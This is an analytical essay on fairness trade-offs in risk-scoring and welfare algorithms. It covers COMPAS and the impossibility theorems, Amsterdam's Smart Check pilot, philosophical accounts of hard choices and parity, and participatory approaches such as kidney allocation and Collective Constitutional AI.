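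- FPR is the false positive rate: among those who do not reoffend, the share whom the tool flags.

The group contains N × p reoffenders, so the tool makes N × p × TPR correct flags. For every correct flag there are (1 − PPV) / PPV wrong ones. Multiplying these gives the number of wrong flags, and dividing by the N × (1 − p) people who do not reoffend gives

FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × TPR.

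Suppose a tool predicts reoffending in groups A and B, each with 1,000 defendants, and its positive predictive value (PPV) and true positive rate (TPR) are both 0.6 in each group. In group A the base rate is 0.5, so 500 people reoffend and the tool flags 300 of them. Since 60 per cent of its flags are correct, it flags 500 people in total, 200 of them wrongly. The false positive rate is 200 out of 500, or 0.40. In group B the base rate is 0.2, so the tool correctly flags 120 of 200 reoffenders and wrongly flags 80 of the other 800 people, a false positive rate of 0.10. Retraining the tool cannot close this gap unless it changes PPV or TPR in at least one group.

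The identity can also be used to calculate what each way of equalising the false positive rates would sacrifice. Lowering group A's rate to 10 per cent while keeping flags 60 per cent reliable would reduce the share of group A's reoffenders that the tool catches from 60 to 15 per cent. Alternatively, the county could let the reliability of a flag differ between groups. If a better tool caught 60 per cent of reoffenders and wrongly flagged 10 per cent of everyone else in both groups, a flag would be correct 86 per cent of the time in group A and 60 per cent in group B. A judge who knew this would have a reason to treat two flagged defendants differently because of their group.

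In the 6,150 Broward County records that Chouldechova analysed, 51 per cent of Black defendants and 39 per cent of white defendants reoffended. Even if COMPAS's flags were equally reliable for both groups and caught the same share of reoffenders in each, this difference would make the false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants. COMPAS also caught a larger share of Black reoffenders than of white ones, which widened the gap. Chouldechova calculated that equalising the false positive rates while keeping flags equally reliable for both groups would mean missing about 70 per cent of Black reoffenders. But she also found that the county would have many more options if it let the reliability of flags differ by a few percentage points, so the share of reoffenders missed depends on how exact an equality people demand.

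Unequal error rates can have serious effects. If a high-risk flag adds six months to a sentence, and the false positive rate is 0.40 for group A and 0.10 for group B, then people in group A who would not have reoffended serve 1.8 months longer on average than similar people in group B.

### A theorem with two exceptions

The COMPAS dispute also prompted a theorem about probability scores, which Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved for any method of scoring, including human judgement. They considered three conditions:

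- Calibration within groups: the scores are calibrated for each group separately, so a given score means the same chance of reoffending in both.
- Balance for the negative class: people who do not reoffend have the same average score in both groups.
- Balance for the positive class: people who reoffend have the same average score in both groups.

No scoring method can meet all three unless the groups have equal base rates or the method predicts perfectly.

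The core of the proof is an equation relating x, the average score of people who reoffend, to y, the average score of people who don't. In a calibrated group, the average score equals the base rate p, so px + (1 − p)y = p, which gives y = p / (1 − p) × (1 − x). If x and y are the same in two groups with different base rates, the equation can hold in both only if x = 1 and y = 0. Everyone who reoffends then scores 1 and everyone else scores 0, which is perfect prediction.

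If the base rates are equal, giving everyone the same score meets all three conditions, but that score is useless for telling people apart. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a method can nearly meet all three only when the data are close to one of the exceptions. They did not recommend which condition to give up.

### Judging by consequences instead

In *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) argue that equal error rates are not worth having. They think a court should estimate each defendant's risk as accurately as it can and treat people with the same risk alike. Costs determine the threshold, as in the benefits office, except that detention has a cost even when it prevents a crime. They would have the court detain everyone whose risk is at least the cost of detention divided by the benefit of preventing a crime.

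If a court judges that a violent crime does four times as much harm as detaining someone, it should detain defendants whose risk of committing one is above 25 per cent. Corbett-Davies and Goel calculated that a court in Broward County that started from this threshold and then equalised false positive rates would have to raise it to about 31 per cent for Black defendants and lower it to about 17 per cent for white defendants. (The 2018 text prints these two figures the other way round, but its discussion makes sense only in this order.) The court would then detain white defendants with a risk of 20 per cent, even though it judges that doing so causes more harm than it prevents. It would also release Black defendants with a risk of 30 per cent, and because most victims of violent crime know their attacker, much of the added harm would fall on Black communities.

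A group's false positive rate can also fall while its treatment gets worse. Suppose police start arresting people in group A for minor drug offences. This adds 500 people who will not reoffend and whom the tool does not flag. The 200 wrong flags are now divided among 1,000 non-reoffenders instead of 500, so group A's false positive rate falls from 0.40 to 0.20, even though nobody in the group is better off and 500 more people have been arrested.

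Calibration is a weak guarantee too. A bank could score applicants by neighbourhood alone, ignoring income. If Black and white applicants from the same neighbourhood default equally often, the scores are calibrated, but the bank can still use them to refuse creditworthy Black applicants who live in poorer areas. Accurate scores may even have to take group membership into account. In Broward County, women with a COMPAS score of 7 reoffended about as often as men with a score of 5, so a judge who treated equal scores the same way would be too harsh on women.

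These are strong objections to using error rates as the goal, but the alternative needs the costs of errors as an input, and the 25 per cent threshold is only a supposition. Chouldechova cites estimates that missing a reoffender is between 2.6 and more than 15 times as costly as wrongly flagging someone. Under the cost rule from the benefits office, those estimates would put the threshold anywhere from 28 per cent to about 6 per cent or lower. Corbett-Davies and Goel's case against equal error rates doesn't depend on a particular ratio, but it assumes that an error costs about the same whoever suffers it. They acknowledge that detaining a Black defendant might do more social harm than detaining a white one, which could justify different thresholds.

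The argument from consequences works best when the same person receives both the benefits and the harms of a decision. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues, 2023), a later paper that Goel co-wrote, applies it to diabetes screening in the United States, where earlier research suggests that patients typically benefit from screening if their risk is above 1.5 per cent. At that threshold, doctors would miss 1.7 per cent of white patients with diabetes and less than 0.1 per cent of Asian patients with it. Doctors could equalise the two rates by screening white patients above 0.9 per cent and Asian patients above 2.5 per cent. But some Asian patients would then go without a test they should have, and some white patients would have one they don't need. The United States can afford to screen everyone who would benefit, so these patients would be worse off only to make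 the two rates equal.

A limited budget makes the choice harder. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues imagine a city with $10,000 to spend on rides to court, where Black residents cost more to transport because they live farther from the courthouse. Maximising appearances produces 730 extra appearances, with about 30 per cent of the rides going to Black residents. Giving Black residents half the rides produces 710. An equal split therefore means 20 more missed appearances, each of which could lead to an arrest, and the researchers say there is "no one 'correct' choice". They put a similar choice to 144 Americans. The most popular option was to allocate rides in proportion to each group's share of the population, many people wanted to give Black residents more than that, and only 19 per cent chose to maximise appearances.

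### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam had to make such a choice when it built Smart Check, a model for deciding which welfare applications to investigate. Investigators can demand bank statements, summon applicants and visit their homes, and they find no wrongdoing in more than half of the applications they investigate. The city wanted to investigate fewer people, find problems in a larger share of investigated cases, avoid bias against vulnerable groups and do better than its caseworkers. It projected that the model would keep up to 125 people out of debt collection and save €2.4 million a year.

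The investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports obtained the model's code and had the city run tests on its confidential data. The newsroom's *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the results, though the city could not exactly reproduce some of its own earlier figures. Smart Check used 15 features of an application, such as the applicant's assets, previous benefits and number of registered addresses. Its designers left out gender, nationality and age, and avoided postcodes because they can stand in for ethnicity. They trained the model on 3,400 past investigations, using the city's judgements of which cases had been "investigation-worthy". The model sent any application that scored above 0.56 for investigation.

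In the autumn of 2021 city staff presented the plan to the Participation Council, a 15-member committee of welfare recipients, advocates and others who represent the city's welfare clients. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that the council's comments persuaded the city to use fewer variables and to drop age, but two more meetings did not win the council over. In March 2022 the council wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and that the city should end it. It called the algorithm "disproportionate", since only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent, but the city continued the experiment.

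Lighthouse Reports compared the original model's results for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants on four measures of fairness:

| Measure | What it describes | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | Share of the group that the model flags | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| False discovery rate | Share of the model's flags that are wrong | 39.60% | 33.33% |
| False positive share | Wrong flags as a share of the whole group | 13.70% | 17.68% |
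| False positive rate | Wrong flags as a share of those who don't need investigation | 25.86% | 43.88% |

The model looks biased against Dutch applicants by the false discovery rate and against non-Dutch applicants by the other three measures. The figures imply that about 47 per cent of Dutch applicants and 60 per cent of non-Dutch applicants needed investigation, according to the city's labels. With base rates that far apart, an imperfect model can't make every measure equal for both groups.

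The city chose to equalise the false positive share because officials wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly across groups. They thought the false discovery rate had more to do with the model's efficiency than with its effect on vulnerable groups. The false positive share is also easier to measure, because the city has to investigate only the people the model flags. To calculate a false positive rate, it must also know how many of the people it did not investigate had nothing wrong with their applications.

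Staff tested the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022 and checked its flags, with no consequences for the applicants. By the city's chosen measure, the model was about 30 per cent more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than those with it, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. It was also more likely to wrongly flag men than women. Caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

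The data scientists then reweighted the training data. Among applicants who had needed investigation, they gave Western nationals more weight and non-Western nationals less. Among applicants who hadn't, they did the opposite. This weakened the statistical link between a non-Western background and a suspicious application. In a new test, the false positive shares of Western and non-Western applicants were almost equal. The city's internal testing also found a 20 per cent improvement in accuracy over caseworkers. But the gap in the false discovery rate grew, and so did an existing gap between full-time parents and other applicants.

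The city's *Researchworthiness* entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register claimed that Smart Check treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics, and that it judged applications better than staff did. A pilot on nearly 1,600 real applications (June to August 2023 according to Lighthouse Reports, April to July according to the register) contradicted both claims. Smart Check sent more people for investigation than caseworkers had, and its flags were hardly any more likely to be correct. Its biases had also reversed, so that it was now 22 per cent more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones.

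The project team wanted about another year to improve the model, but Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, ended the pilot in November 2023. He later said he would have found such a biased algorithm very hard to justify. The city estimated it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 on the consulting firm Deloitte.

### Which failures were technical

Some of Smart Check's problems were technical. Its labels were open to interpretation, as the city admitted, and may have carried over the biases of past investigators. The city could have defined "investigation-worthy" more strictly and had two people judge each file independently. It could also have investigated a random sample of applications, because its records covered mainly people already selected for investigation.

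The threshold of 0.56 was another technical problem. Under the cost rule, it is right for someone who thinks a wrongful investigation is about 1.3 times as bad as a missed case, provided the scores are calibrated. But more than half of the training cases were labelled "investigation-worthy", whereas caseworkers flagged only around 7 per cent of people. If half the training cases and 7 per cent of real applications needed investigation, and the two sets were otherwise alike, an application scoring 0.56 would have about a 9 per cent chance of needing investigation. The threshold would then suit someone who thinks a missed case is ten times as bad as a wrongful investigation. The true rate is unknown, but a mismatch like this can change the weighting of the two errors without anyone deciding to change it. Lighthouse Reports thinks the city could easily have fixed the excess of flags by raising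 the threshold.

The reversed biases are harder to explain. The people who applied in the summer of 2023 may have differed from those in the older data, and the reweighting may have corrected for a pattern that no longer held. Chance may also explain some of the reversal. If half of the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged about 15 per cent of them, a gap of 22 per cent between the sexes would arise by chance about one time in nine. A longer pilot could have tested both explanations.

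Even with better engineering, the city would have had to choose which measure to equalise. Suppose a repaired model wrongly flagged 14 per cent of all Dutch applicants and 14 per cent of all non-Dutch applicants, as the city wanted. With the base rates in the table's data, applicants who didn't need investigation would have a 26 per cent chance of being flagged if they were Dutch and a 35 per cent chance if they were not. The non-Dutch applicants could reasonably call that unfair. If the city instead equalised these chances at 26 per cent, the model would wrongly flag 14 per cent of all Dutch applicants but only 10 per cent of all non-Dutch applicants. Which is fairer depends on whether the city cares more about the burden on each group or the risk to each person who doesn't need investigation.

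The city also had to choose which groups to protect. It corrected for nationality but not for other characteristics, and it never checked whether the model treated parents differently. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, warned that a model could be fair to migrants overall but unfair to migrant women, or to those in certain postcodes. Nobody can test every combination, because ten yes-or-no characteristics produce 1,024 of them, and 1,600 applications would provide fewer than two people for each on average.

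Another question is what to compare the model with. By stopping the pilot, Amsterdam went back to caseworkers whose decisions it had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, pointed out that this was also a decision. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member of the Participation Council, agreed that the old process discriminated and said the council had always thought so. The Participation Council wanted the city to deal with other problems, such as benefits that had not kept up with the cost of living. Elisabeth IJmker, a member of the city council, told reporters for the Pulitzer Center story that the city had never settled the political questions behind the project, including what counts as bias. The city council had learned of the pilot only in the month it was due to start.

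### What the theorems do not forbid

The theorems show that certain measures can't be made equal at the same time. They don't imply that moving closer to equality on one measure always means moving further from it on another. Lighthouse Reports therefore draws too strong a lesson from the case when it claims that reducing bias by one definition "will always result in increased bias according to another definition".

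The table's figures provide a counterexample. The model flags 346 of every 1,000 Dutch applicants, 137 of them wrongly. If the city left those results alone and flagged non-Dutch applicants at the same rate, with the same number of wrong flags, the groups would be exactly equal on statistical parity, the false discovery rate and the false positive share. The gap in the false positive rate would shrink from 18 percentage points to 8, with rates of 26 and 34 per cent. All four gaps would narrow, although the base rates would still differ. But the city would miss 145 more cases for every 1,000 non-Dutch applicants. This would be a worse model on most views of what the city wanted, though a city that looked only at the gaps might still choose it.

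Lighthouse Reports also defines the false positive share and the false positive rate separately but sometimes swaps them in describing results. It describes the city as equalising the share, then credits it with progress on the rate. In the table, the non-Dutch figure is 29 per cent higher than the Dutch figure by share and 70 per cent higher by rate. Chouldechova's result concerns the false positive rate, whereas the false positive share is the share of people flagged multiplied by the false discovery rate, so those three measures can all be equal across groups whatever the base rates.

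### When changing the wider system helps

Fazelpour (2024), in *Disciplining Deliberation*, argues that people often mistake a trade-off within a model for a conflict between the values themselves. When a chart shows that a fairer model is less accurate, many people conclude that society must give up some accuracy to be fair, and argue about how much. Fazelpour's first reply is that the sacrifice may not exist even within the model. Requiring fairness can never raise the accuracy of the best available model, but many models are often almost equally accurate and differ in how they treat groups. A developer who compares them may find a fairer one with little or no loss of accuracy.

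He then gives three sets of considerations that come between a model and its effects on people. The first is validity and relevance, or whether the quantities in the chart measure what people care about. One American healthcare model used spending on a patient as a stand-in for the patient's need for care, but spending was an especially poor guide to the needs of Black patients. A better measure of need can make the model both fairer and more accurate about what doctors want to know, so designers should look for one before arguing about how to balance fairness and accuracy.

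Compositionality is how a model works together with the people and other software around it. A doctor may make better decisions with a slightly less accurate model whose reasoning she can follow, because she can tell when to overrule it. The model's errors can also offset or add to those of the people using it. In Amsterdam's first tests, Smart Check was harder on men and non-Dutch applicants while the caseworkers were harder on women and Dutch nationals, so their errors might have partly cancelled out. In the pilot, the model was harder on the same groups as the caseworkers, so using both could have added to the burden on those groups.

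The last set of considerations is dynamics, or how effects develop over time. If a bank equalises its approval rates by lending to people who can't repay, their defaults may damage their credit records and widen the gap the bank wanted to close. Keeping a less accurate model that its users understand can also lead to better decisions later, because an update may make the model more accurate overall but wrong in cases where they had learned to trust it.

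Fazelpour accepts that real conflicts between values remain and that a wider view reveals new ones. Involving more people in a decision can improve it but also delay it. Precision also has drawbacks. People who disagree about what makes a "good applicant" can sometimes work together because the phrase is vague, and a designer who defines it exactly may restart the argument.

The premises behind a trade-off suggest which changes to the wider system will remove it. When groups have equal positive predictive values and true positive rates, their false positive rates differ only if their base rates differ and prediction is imperfect. The difference matters because a wrong flag does harm. Narrowing the gap in base rates, improving prediction, or reducing the harm from a wrong flag can help.

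Recorded base rates may differ between groups even when the true rates are the same. If half the people in each of two groups reoffend, but police catch 80 per cent of reoffenders in one group and 60 per cent in the other, the recorded rates will be 40 and 30 per cent. In that case, better measurement would remove the conflict, although arrest records alone can't show whether this happened in Broward County. Corbett-Davies and Goel suggest predicting arrests for violent crime, which researchers believe are less distorted than arrests for minor offences.

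Better prediction reduces the conflict but does not remove it. If engineers halved every error in the example with groups A and B, the false positive rates would fall from 0.40 and 0.10 to 0.20 and 0.05, halving the gap between them. The two groups would still be equal on the other two measures, with 80 per cent of flagged people reoffending and the tool catching 80 per cent of reoffenders in each group.

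A change can also make errors less harmful or a resource less scarce. If courts held hearings by video, people would not need rides to the courthouse, so no one would have to choose between getting the most people to court and sharing the rides equally. Where the shortage remains, as with donated livers, someone must still decide who goes without, even with better predictions. The conflict also remains, however widely designers define the system, if real base rates differ, predictions are still imperfect and wrong flags still hurt people. Many of the remedies also cost money that a city could spend on something else.

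Amsterdam might have made a wrong flag much less harmful by sending a letter asking for a missing document instead of starting an investigation. But the city had limited power to soften the consequences for people who made mistakes. Its spokesperson told the reporters that the national welfare system "creates distrust and obliges municipalities to punish". De Zwart suggested using an algorithm for a different goal, finding people who are entitled to welfare but have not applied. Its mistakes would probably do far less harm, since a wrong flag might mean only an unnecessary offer of help.

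## The view that the people affected must decide

Amsterdam consulted its welfare clients about Smart Check but kept the decision for itself. Supporters of a third view think the people a system affects should settle its contested questions, or at least be able to make designers reconsider them. Their reasons are that experts sometimes have no agreed standard to apply, and that even when experts find a good answer, they may have no right to impose it.

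### Questions without a standard

*Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz, 2021) develops the first reason by distinguishing *normative uncertainty* from *normative indeterminacy*. In normative uncertainty, a standard exists but the system hasn't learned it yet. In normative indeterminacy, people have no agreed standard for judging the system, so collecting more data can't complete its specification.

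Suppose a benefits clerk doesn't know whether money from a relative counts as income. If the office has a rule, the clerk can look it up, and a model could learn it from past decisions. If the office has never had a rule, past decisions show only what various clerks happened to do. A model trained on them will still classify each gift as income or not, but applicants and taxpayers can disagree about whether gifts should count.

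In an earlier version of the paper, Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2020) discuss a dispute over Rekognition, Amazon's face-recognition service. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) used the service to compare photographs of members of Congress with public arrest photographs. It wrongly matched some members, 40 per cent of whom were people of colour. The ACLU concluded that the service was unsafe for uses such as policing. Amazon's researchers replied that the ACLU had used a lower confidence threshold than Amazon recommended for high-risk tasks.

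A new test at the recommended threshold could settle part of this dispute. But the two sides also used different standards, and testing cannot show which one should apply to police work. Amazon judged the service by how well it worked under the conditions agreed with customers. Dobbe and colleagues think the ACLU's position rested on the idea that correcting wrong matches afterwards is politically unacceptable, because it imposes Amazon's definition of harm on everyone who encounters the system.

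A rough way to tell the two kinds of problem apart is to ask each side what finding would change its mind. If both name the same finding, they probably agree on the standard and are missing a fact, but if neither can name one, more testing is unlikely to help.

The absence of a standard doesn't by itself show that the affected people should supply one, because a court, a regulator or an elected council could do it instead.

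### Three readings of vagueness

Dobbe and colleagues attribute the missing standards to vagueness. If someone removes grains from a heap of sand one at a time, it is hard to say when the sand stops being a heap. "Safe" is vague in a similar way. Philosophers explain vagueness in different ways, and Dobbe and colleagues match three of these explanations to kinds of feedback that AI researchers favour.

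Epistemicists think a heap begins at an exact number of grains, although nobody knows the number. Applied to AI, this view implies that the question of whether a system is safe has a right answer, and that designers need more information to find it. Dobbe and colleagues classify Russell's and MacAskill's proposals as epistemicist. The form of feedback that fits this view is preference learning, which works badly when people rarely reveal their preferences or when observing them would invade their privacy.

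*Ontic incomparabilism* holds that even someone who knew every fact about the sand couldn't show where the heap begins. Its counterpart in ethics is value pluralism, the view that no single scheme can capture everything people value. The matching form of feedback is refusal, which means rejecting a system outright. Luke Stark has compared facial recognition to plutonium and wants regulation so strict that hardly anyone uses it. Refusal can stop a harmful system, but Dobbe and colleagues doubt that it can produce a better one without other forms of feedback.

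According to *semantic indeterminism*, the boundary of a word depends on the community that uses it. Persians and Romans could draw the line for a heap in different places without either being mistaken. Dobbe and colleagues place much fairness research under this view because that research offers many definitions of fairness for different settings. Designers who take this view get feedback by comparing results across groups to see whether they are equitable, and then adjust the system. They still have to decide whose definition to use.

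Philosophical views about values don't strictly determine engineering choices. A designer can study people's preferences to learn how a community uses the word "fair" without believing that the word has a hidden exact boundary. Someone who thinks all values are comparable can still refuse a system because they are sure it is harmful. The practical warning doesn't depend on how closely the philosophy and the engineering are linked, because comparisons between two chatbot responses, for instance, can't show that people would rather have no chatbot.

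### Where designers should ask, and what dissent is for

Dobbe and colleagues want designers to gather all these kinds of feedback through four practices, which form a cycle because a problem in one can mean returning to another.

The first, *sociotechnical specification*, means agreeing on what the system is for, who will run it and how people can object. Including more people can increase trust but makes it harder to reach a workable decision. At this point, applicants to the benefits office could ask why it wants to find people it overpaid rather than people it owes money.

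*Featurization* is deciding what the model can represent. A model that cannot record an illness may misclassify a missed appointment. A model that counts changes of address as a warning sign may penalise homeless people, who might never learn that they should contest it. Dobbe and colleagues think that if objections persist and no consensus emerges, designers should keep the option of not building the system.

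During *optimization*, designers train the model and adjust it to meet their criteria. They have to divide their effort between verification, which checks that the system meets its specification, and validation, which checks that it works acceptably in its real setting. (Dobbe and colleagues swap the usual slogans. Engineers normally say that verification asks whether they built the system right, and validation whether they built the right system.)

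Once *integration* brings the system into use, people need *exit*, the ability to leave, and *voice*, the ability to get the system changed. An applicant who depends on benefits can't realistically leave, so the office should give her a stronger voice than a shop gives its customers.

All four practices depend on dissent, which Dobbe and colleagues define as purposeful feedback that "lies outside the distribution of previous inputs" and challenges the existing consensus. In a reward model, a complaint becomes one more comparison between the available options, but a dissenter may reject all of them, as Amsterdam's client council did when it asked the city to end the experiment. Dobbe and colleagues take the idea from the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, who thinks dissent keeps a majority deliberating and willing to treat its policies as experiments. The four practices help designers see where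 to listen for dissent, but Dobbe and colleagues don't specify how much of it should be enough to stop a system.

### Options that are on a par

The phrase "hard choices" comes from the philosopher Ruth Chang. In *The possibility of parity*, Chang (2002) argued that besides being better, worse or equally good, one thing can be on a par with another.

Suppose the benefits office must choose between two models. With the private model, which uses only the application form, the office would wrongly investigate 90 people a year. With the accurate model, which also uses applicants' bank statements, it would wrongly investigate 60. After careful thought, the director judges that neither model is better overall.

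If the private model and the accurate model were equally good, even a slight improvement to one would make it the better choice. Suppose the office changes the private model to delete its files after eleven months instead of twelve. The new version is better than the old one, but the director still doesn't think it is better than the accurate model, so the original two weren't equal. Philosophers call this the small-improvement argument.

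It leaves open whether the two models can be compared at all. Andersson's *Parity and Comparability* (2016) divides Chang's case for parity into three parts. Chang argues first that none of the three standard relations (better, worse or equally good) holds between the items, then that the items are still comparable, and finally that vagueness doesn't explain the first two results.

For the second part, she uses a chain of small steps. A private model that led to 500 wrongful investigations would be clearly worse than the accurate model, so the two would be comparable. We could then improve the private model by removing one wrongful investigation at a time until only 90 remained. Chang thinks that such a small step can't make a comparable pair incomparable, so the final pair must be comparable too.

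In *Heaps and Chains*, Elson (2014) objects that "is comparable with" is itself vague. In the puzzle of the heap, each step also looks harmless, but the conclusion is false. He thinks Chang has ruled out only one of two ways vagueness could undermine her argument.

The director's difficulty has other possible explanations. She may not know which model is better, in which case the improvement is too small compared with her uncertainty to change her mind. Or "better" may be too vague to rank these models, as Espinoza argues in *The small improvement argument* (2008). In *Human in the Loop!*, Chang says the explanation matters for decision-making machines because a chooser may toss a coin in the other cases but not when options are on a par.

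| Why neither model seems better | What the designers can do | Does Chang allow a coin toss? |
|---|---|---|
| Ignorance: nobody knows which is better | Collect evidence, or weigh the possibilities by probability | Yes |
| Vagueness: "better" isn't exact enough | Agree on a more exact meaning | Yes |
| Incomparability: no comparison is possible | Choose arbitrarily | Yes |
| Parity: comparable, but neither better nor equal | Deliberate, then commit to one | No |

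Chang's permission in the first row concerns only how the options relate to each other. If a month of testing could show the office which model is better, tossing a coin first would usually be foolish.

Parity is a problem for a system that gives each option a single score, because any two scores are either equal or one is higher. Chang offers a proof in *Parity, interval value, and choice* that giving each option a range of scores doesn't solve this. But the philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz notes that a more complex representation might work, such as a list of numbers for each option. The Pareto frontier already uses a list, since it keeps privacy and accuracy separate. Parity is therefore not a problem for mathematics in general.

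Another difficulty, which Laitinen and Sahlgren (2023) point out, is that parity is not transitive. The improved private model is on a par with the accurate model, and the accurate model is on a par with the original private model, but the improved private model is better than the original. A program that compares options in pairs and switches freely between those on a par could start with the improved private model, switch to the accurate one and finish with the original, which is worse than the model it started with. The office can prevent this by making the program keep a record of every option it has rejected.

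Chang wants AI systems to recognise hard choices and hand them to people. She told the Oxford student newspaper Cherwell, in *Ruth Chang* (2026), that a person should then settle the choice by committing to one option, and accepted that such systems will be expensive to build. *The Parity Model*, from Oxford's Faculty of Law, describes a publicly funded project she leads to develop the idea. Referring hard choices to people is easiest when the choices are rare and can wait. There is no time to consult anyone when a car is about to brake, so its designers would have to identify the hard choices and settle them in advance.

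### From one chooser to many

Chang's account describes one person making a choice. Dobbe and colleagues acknowledge that they are extending it to groups of people with different interests and unequal power. The extension has three weak points.

A group can disagree without anyone facing a hard choice in Chang's sense. Suppose every applicant is sure that the private model is better and every fraud investigator is sure that the accurate one is. The office has a conflict, but nobody thinks the models are on a par. Normative indeterminacy describes this case better than parity does.

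Commitment also works differently when other people have to live with the result. Chang thinks a person choosing between two careers can create a reason for one by putting her will behind it, and so help decide what kind of person she becomes. But if the director puts her will behind the accurate model, she commits applicants to showing their bank statements. A coin toss may even be more acceptable for a group than for one person, because it gives each side the same chance.

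The third weak point is that a rule for groups that seems sensible can fail when options are on a par. Under this rule, a change is an improvement if it is better for someone and not worse for anyone. The philosopher Brian Hedden argues that the rule is false because it can rank options in a circle. Suppose Ann and Bob each regard a private service and an accurate service as on a par, even if either service gets a small upgrade. The provider can offer four packages.

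| Package | Ann gets | Bob gets |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Private | Accurate, upgraded |
| 2 | Private, upgraded | Private |
| 3 | Accurate | Private, upgraded |
| 4 | Accurate, upgraded | Accurate |

Moving from package 1 to 2, or from 3 to 4, is better for Ann and not worse for Bob. Moving from 2 to 3, or from 4 back to 1, is better for Bob and not worse for Ann. Each move passes the test, but together the four lead back to package 1, so a company that adopted every proposal to which nobody had a good objection could repeat them forever. The rule avoids this cycle if it requires each change to be *at least as good* for everyone else, but then it approves none of these moves.

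Parity gives designers a reason to distrust a single score, but showing who should choose for a group requires a separate argument about authority.

### Correct answers without authority

If pollsters could predict elections perfectly, a country could cancel its election, install the predicted winner, and get the government its voters wanted. Many citizens would still object that nobody had elected it. Similarly, a perfect model of what applicants value wouldn't by itself give a benefits office the right to act on it.

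The philosopher Iason Gabriel treats AI alignment, the task of making AI act in accordance with human values, as partly a political problem. In *Artificial intelligence, values, and alignment* (2020), he argues that people with different moral beliefs need principles they can all endorse as fair, and that finding such principles is more important than identifying the true morality. Learning values from examples doesn't avoid the problem, because someone still has to decide whose examples the system should learn from.

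Gabriel's argument supports fair principles more directly than it supports participation. He considers three ways to find such principles: looking for values that many moral traditions already share, asking which principles people would choose if they didn't know their own place in society, and combining people's views by voting. A philosopher could attempt the second without consulting anyone.

Technical systems can also hide that someone has made a choice. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, calls this "value laundering". An official who wants to cut spending could choose a model that refuses more applications, then blame the model for the refusals. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) describes a related danger in recruitment. An employer asks a language model for candidates with a "strong culture fit", and the model applies one meaning of the phrase and scores the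 candidates. The employer may think the scores are objective, although another meaning could have produced a different ranking.

Caputo proposes requiring government agencies to record how they set a system's weights, which error rates they accept and how they handle trade-offs. Applicants at the benefits office could then find out and challenge its cost ratio. AI could also help by showing legislators how changing an assumption, such as the value of a statistical life, would change a conclusion.

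Caputo's remedy gives affected people information and a way to object, while leaving the decision with public officials. That may be enough for many choices, especially where voters can remove the people in charge. It gives less protection to people who can't vote or are too few for politicians to notice, and voters can't remove the people who run a private company.

### Who makes the trade-offs now

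The people who build AI often don't think these choices are theirs. For *Method, Mind, and Morality*, Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) conducted 30 interviews with AI professionals in 2021 and 27 in 2023, asking about trade-offs between their field's goals and values. Some denied that there were such trade-offs. One thought that ethics and profit went together because nobody would buy an untrustworthy model.

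Those who did see trade-offs consistently left the decisions to other people or institutions. One manager expected companies to recruit people from outside the field to make them. A senior policy specialist thought his job was to point out competing goals to others, who would then choose between them. Another participant had served on an AI ethics committee at a large international organisation. The committee broke up after its members failed to agree on any standard.

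But one participant, whose company had the chance to automate a university's scholarship decisions for a government, blocked the project and tried to persuade the government it was a bad idea. Anthis and colleagues designed the study to build a theory, not to measure opinion, and they don't count how many participants gave each kind of answer. The interviews show how a trade-off can end up with nobody feeling responsible for it, but not how often this happens.

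### What participation has changed

The longest American example, which David Robinson describes in *Voices in the Code* (2022), concerns donated kidneys. In the early 2000s, the body that runs the national transplant system began to reconsider its rules for allocating them. An early proposal would have given great weight to the extra years of life each patient could expect from a transplant. It was expected to add more years of life in total but favoured younger patients, and many people objected at public meetings and in written comments.

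A later proposal would have matched most kidneys to patients of a similar age, but federal officials warned that this might break the law against age discrimination. Under the system that took effect in December 2014, the best 20 per cent of kidneys go first to the 20 per cent of adult patients who are predicted to live longest after a transplant. The new rules also count waiting time from the start of dialysis, even if a doctor put the patient on the list later. This helped Black patients, who often joined the list late.

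Public participation changed the objective function for allocating kidneys, but it took about ten years. It also relied on technical work, because analysts simulated each proposal so that people could argue about its likely results before any patient missed out on a transplant. The public process couldn't settle everything, and the law ruled out one option that experts had favoured.

WeBuildAI, a 2019 project by Min Kyung Lee and colleagues, gave participants a more direct part in the calculation. The researchers worked with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity whose volunteers carry surplus food to organisations that need it. About two dozen donors, volunteers, recipients and staff took part. Participants compared possible deliveries or wrote scoring rules, and the researchers built a model of each person's views. For each donation, the models ranked the possible recipients, and the system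 combined the rankings using the Borda count.

In tests on past donations, the resulting algorithm sent more food to poorer areas than the charity's staff had, without making volunteers travel farther. The participants also chose how much each group's votes should count and gave the most weight to the charity's staff. The project shows that a small group whose members share most of their goals can design a working rule for a local service. People who disagree about whether a service should exist would find this much harder.

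AI companies have tried consultation on a larger scale. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked roughly 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot, in an experiment called Collective Constitutional AI. Participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Anthropic then trained one model on statements with broad support across opinion groups and another on principles written by its staff. The two sets of principles overlapped by about half. The model trained on the public's principles showed less social bias in tests than the other model and did about as well in language and mathematics.

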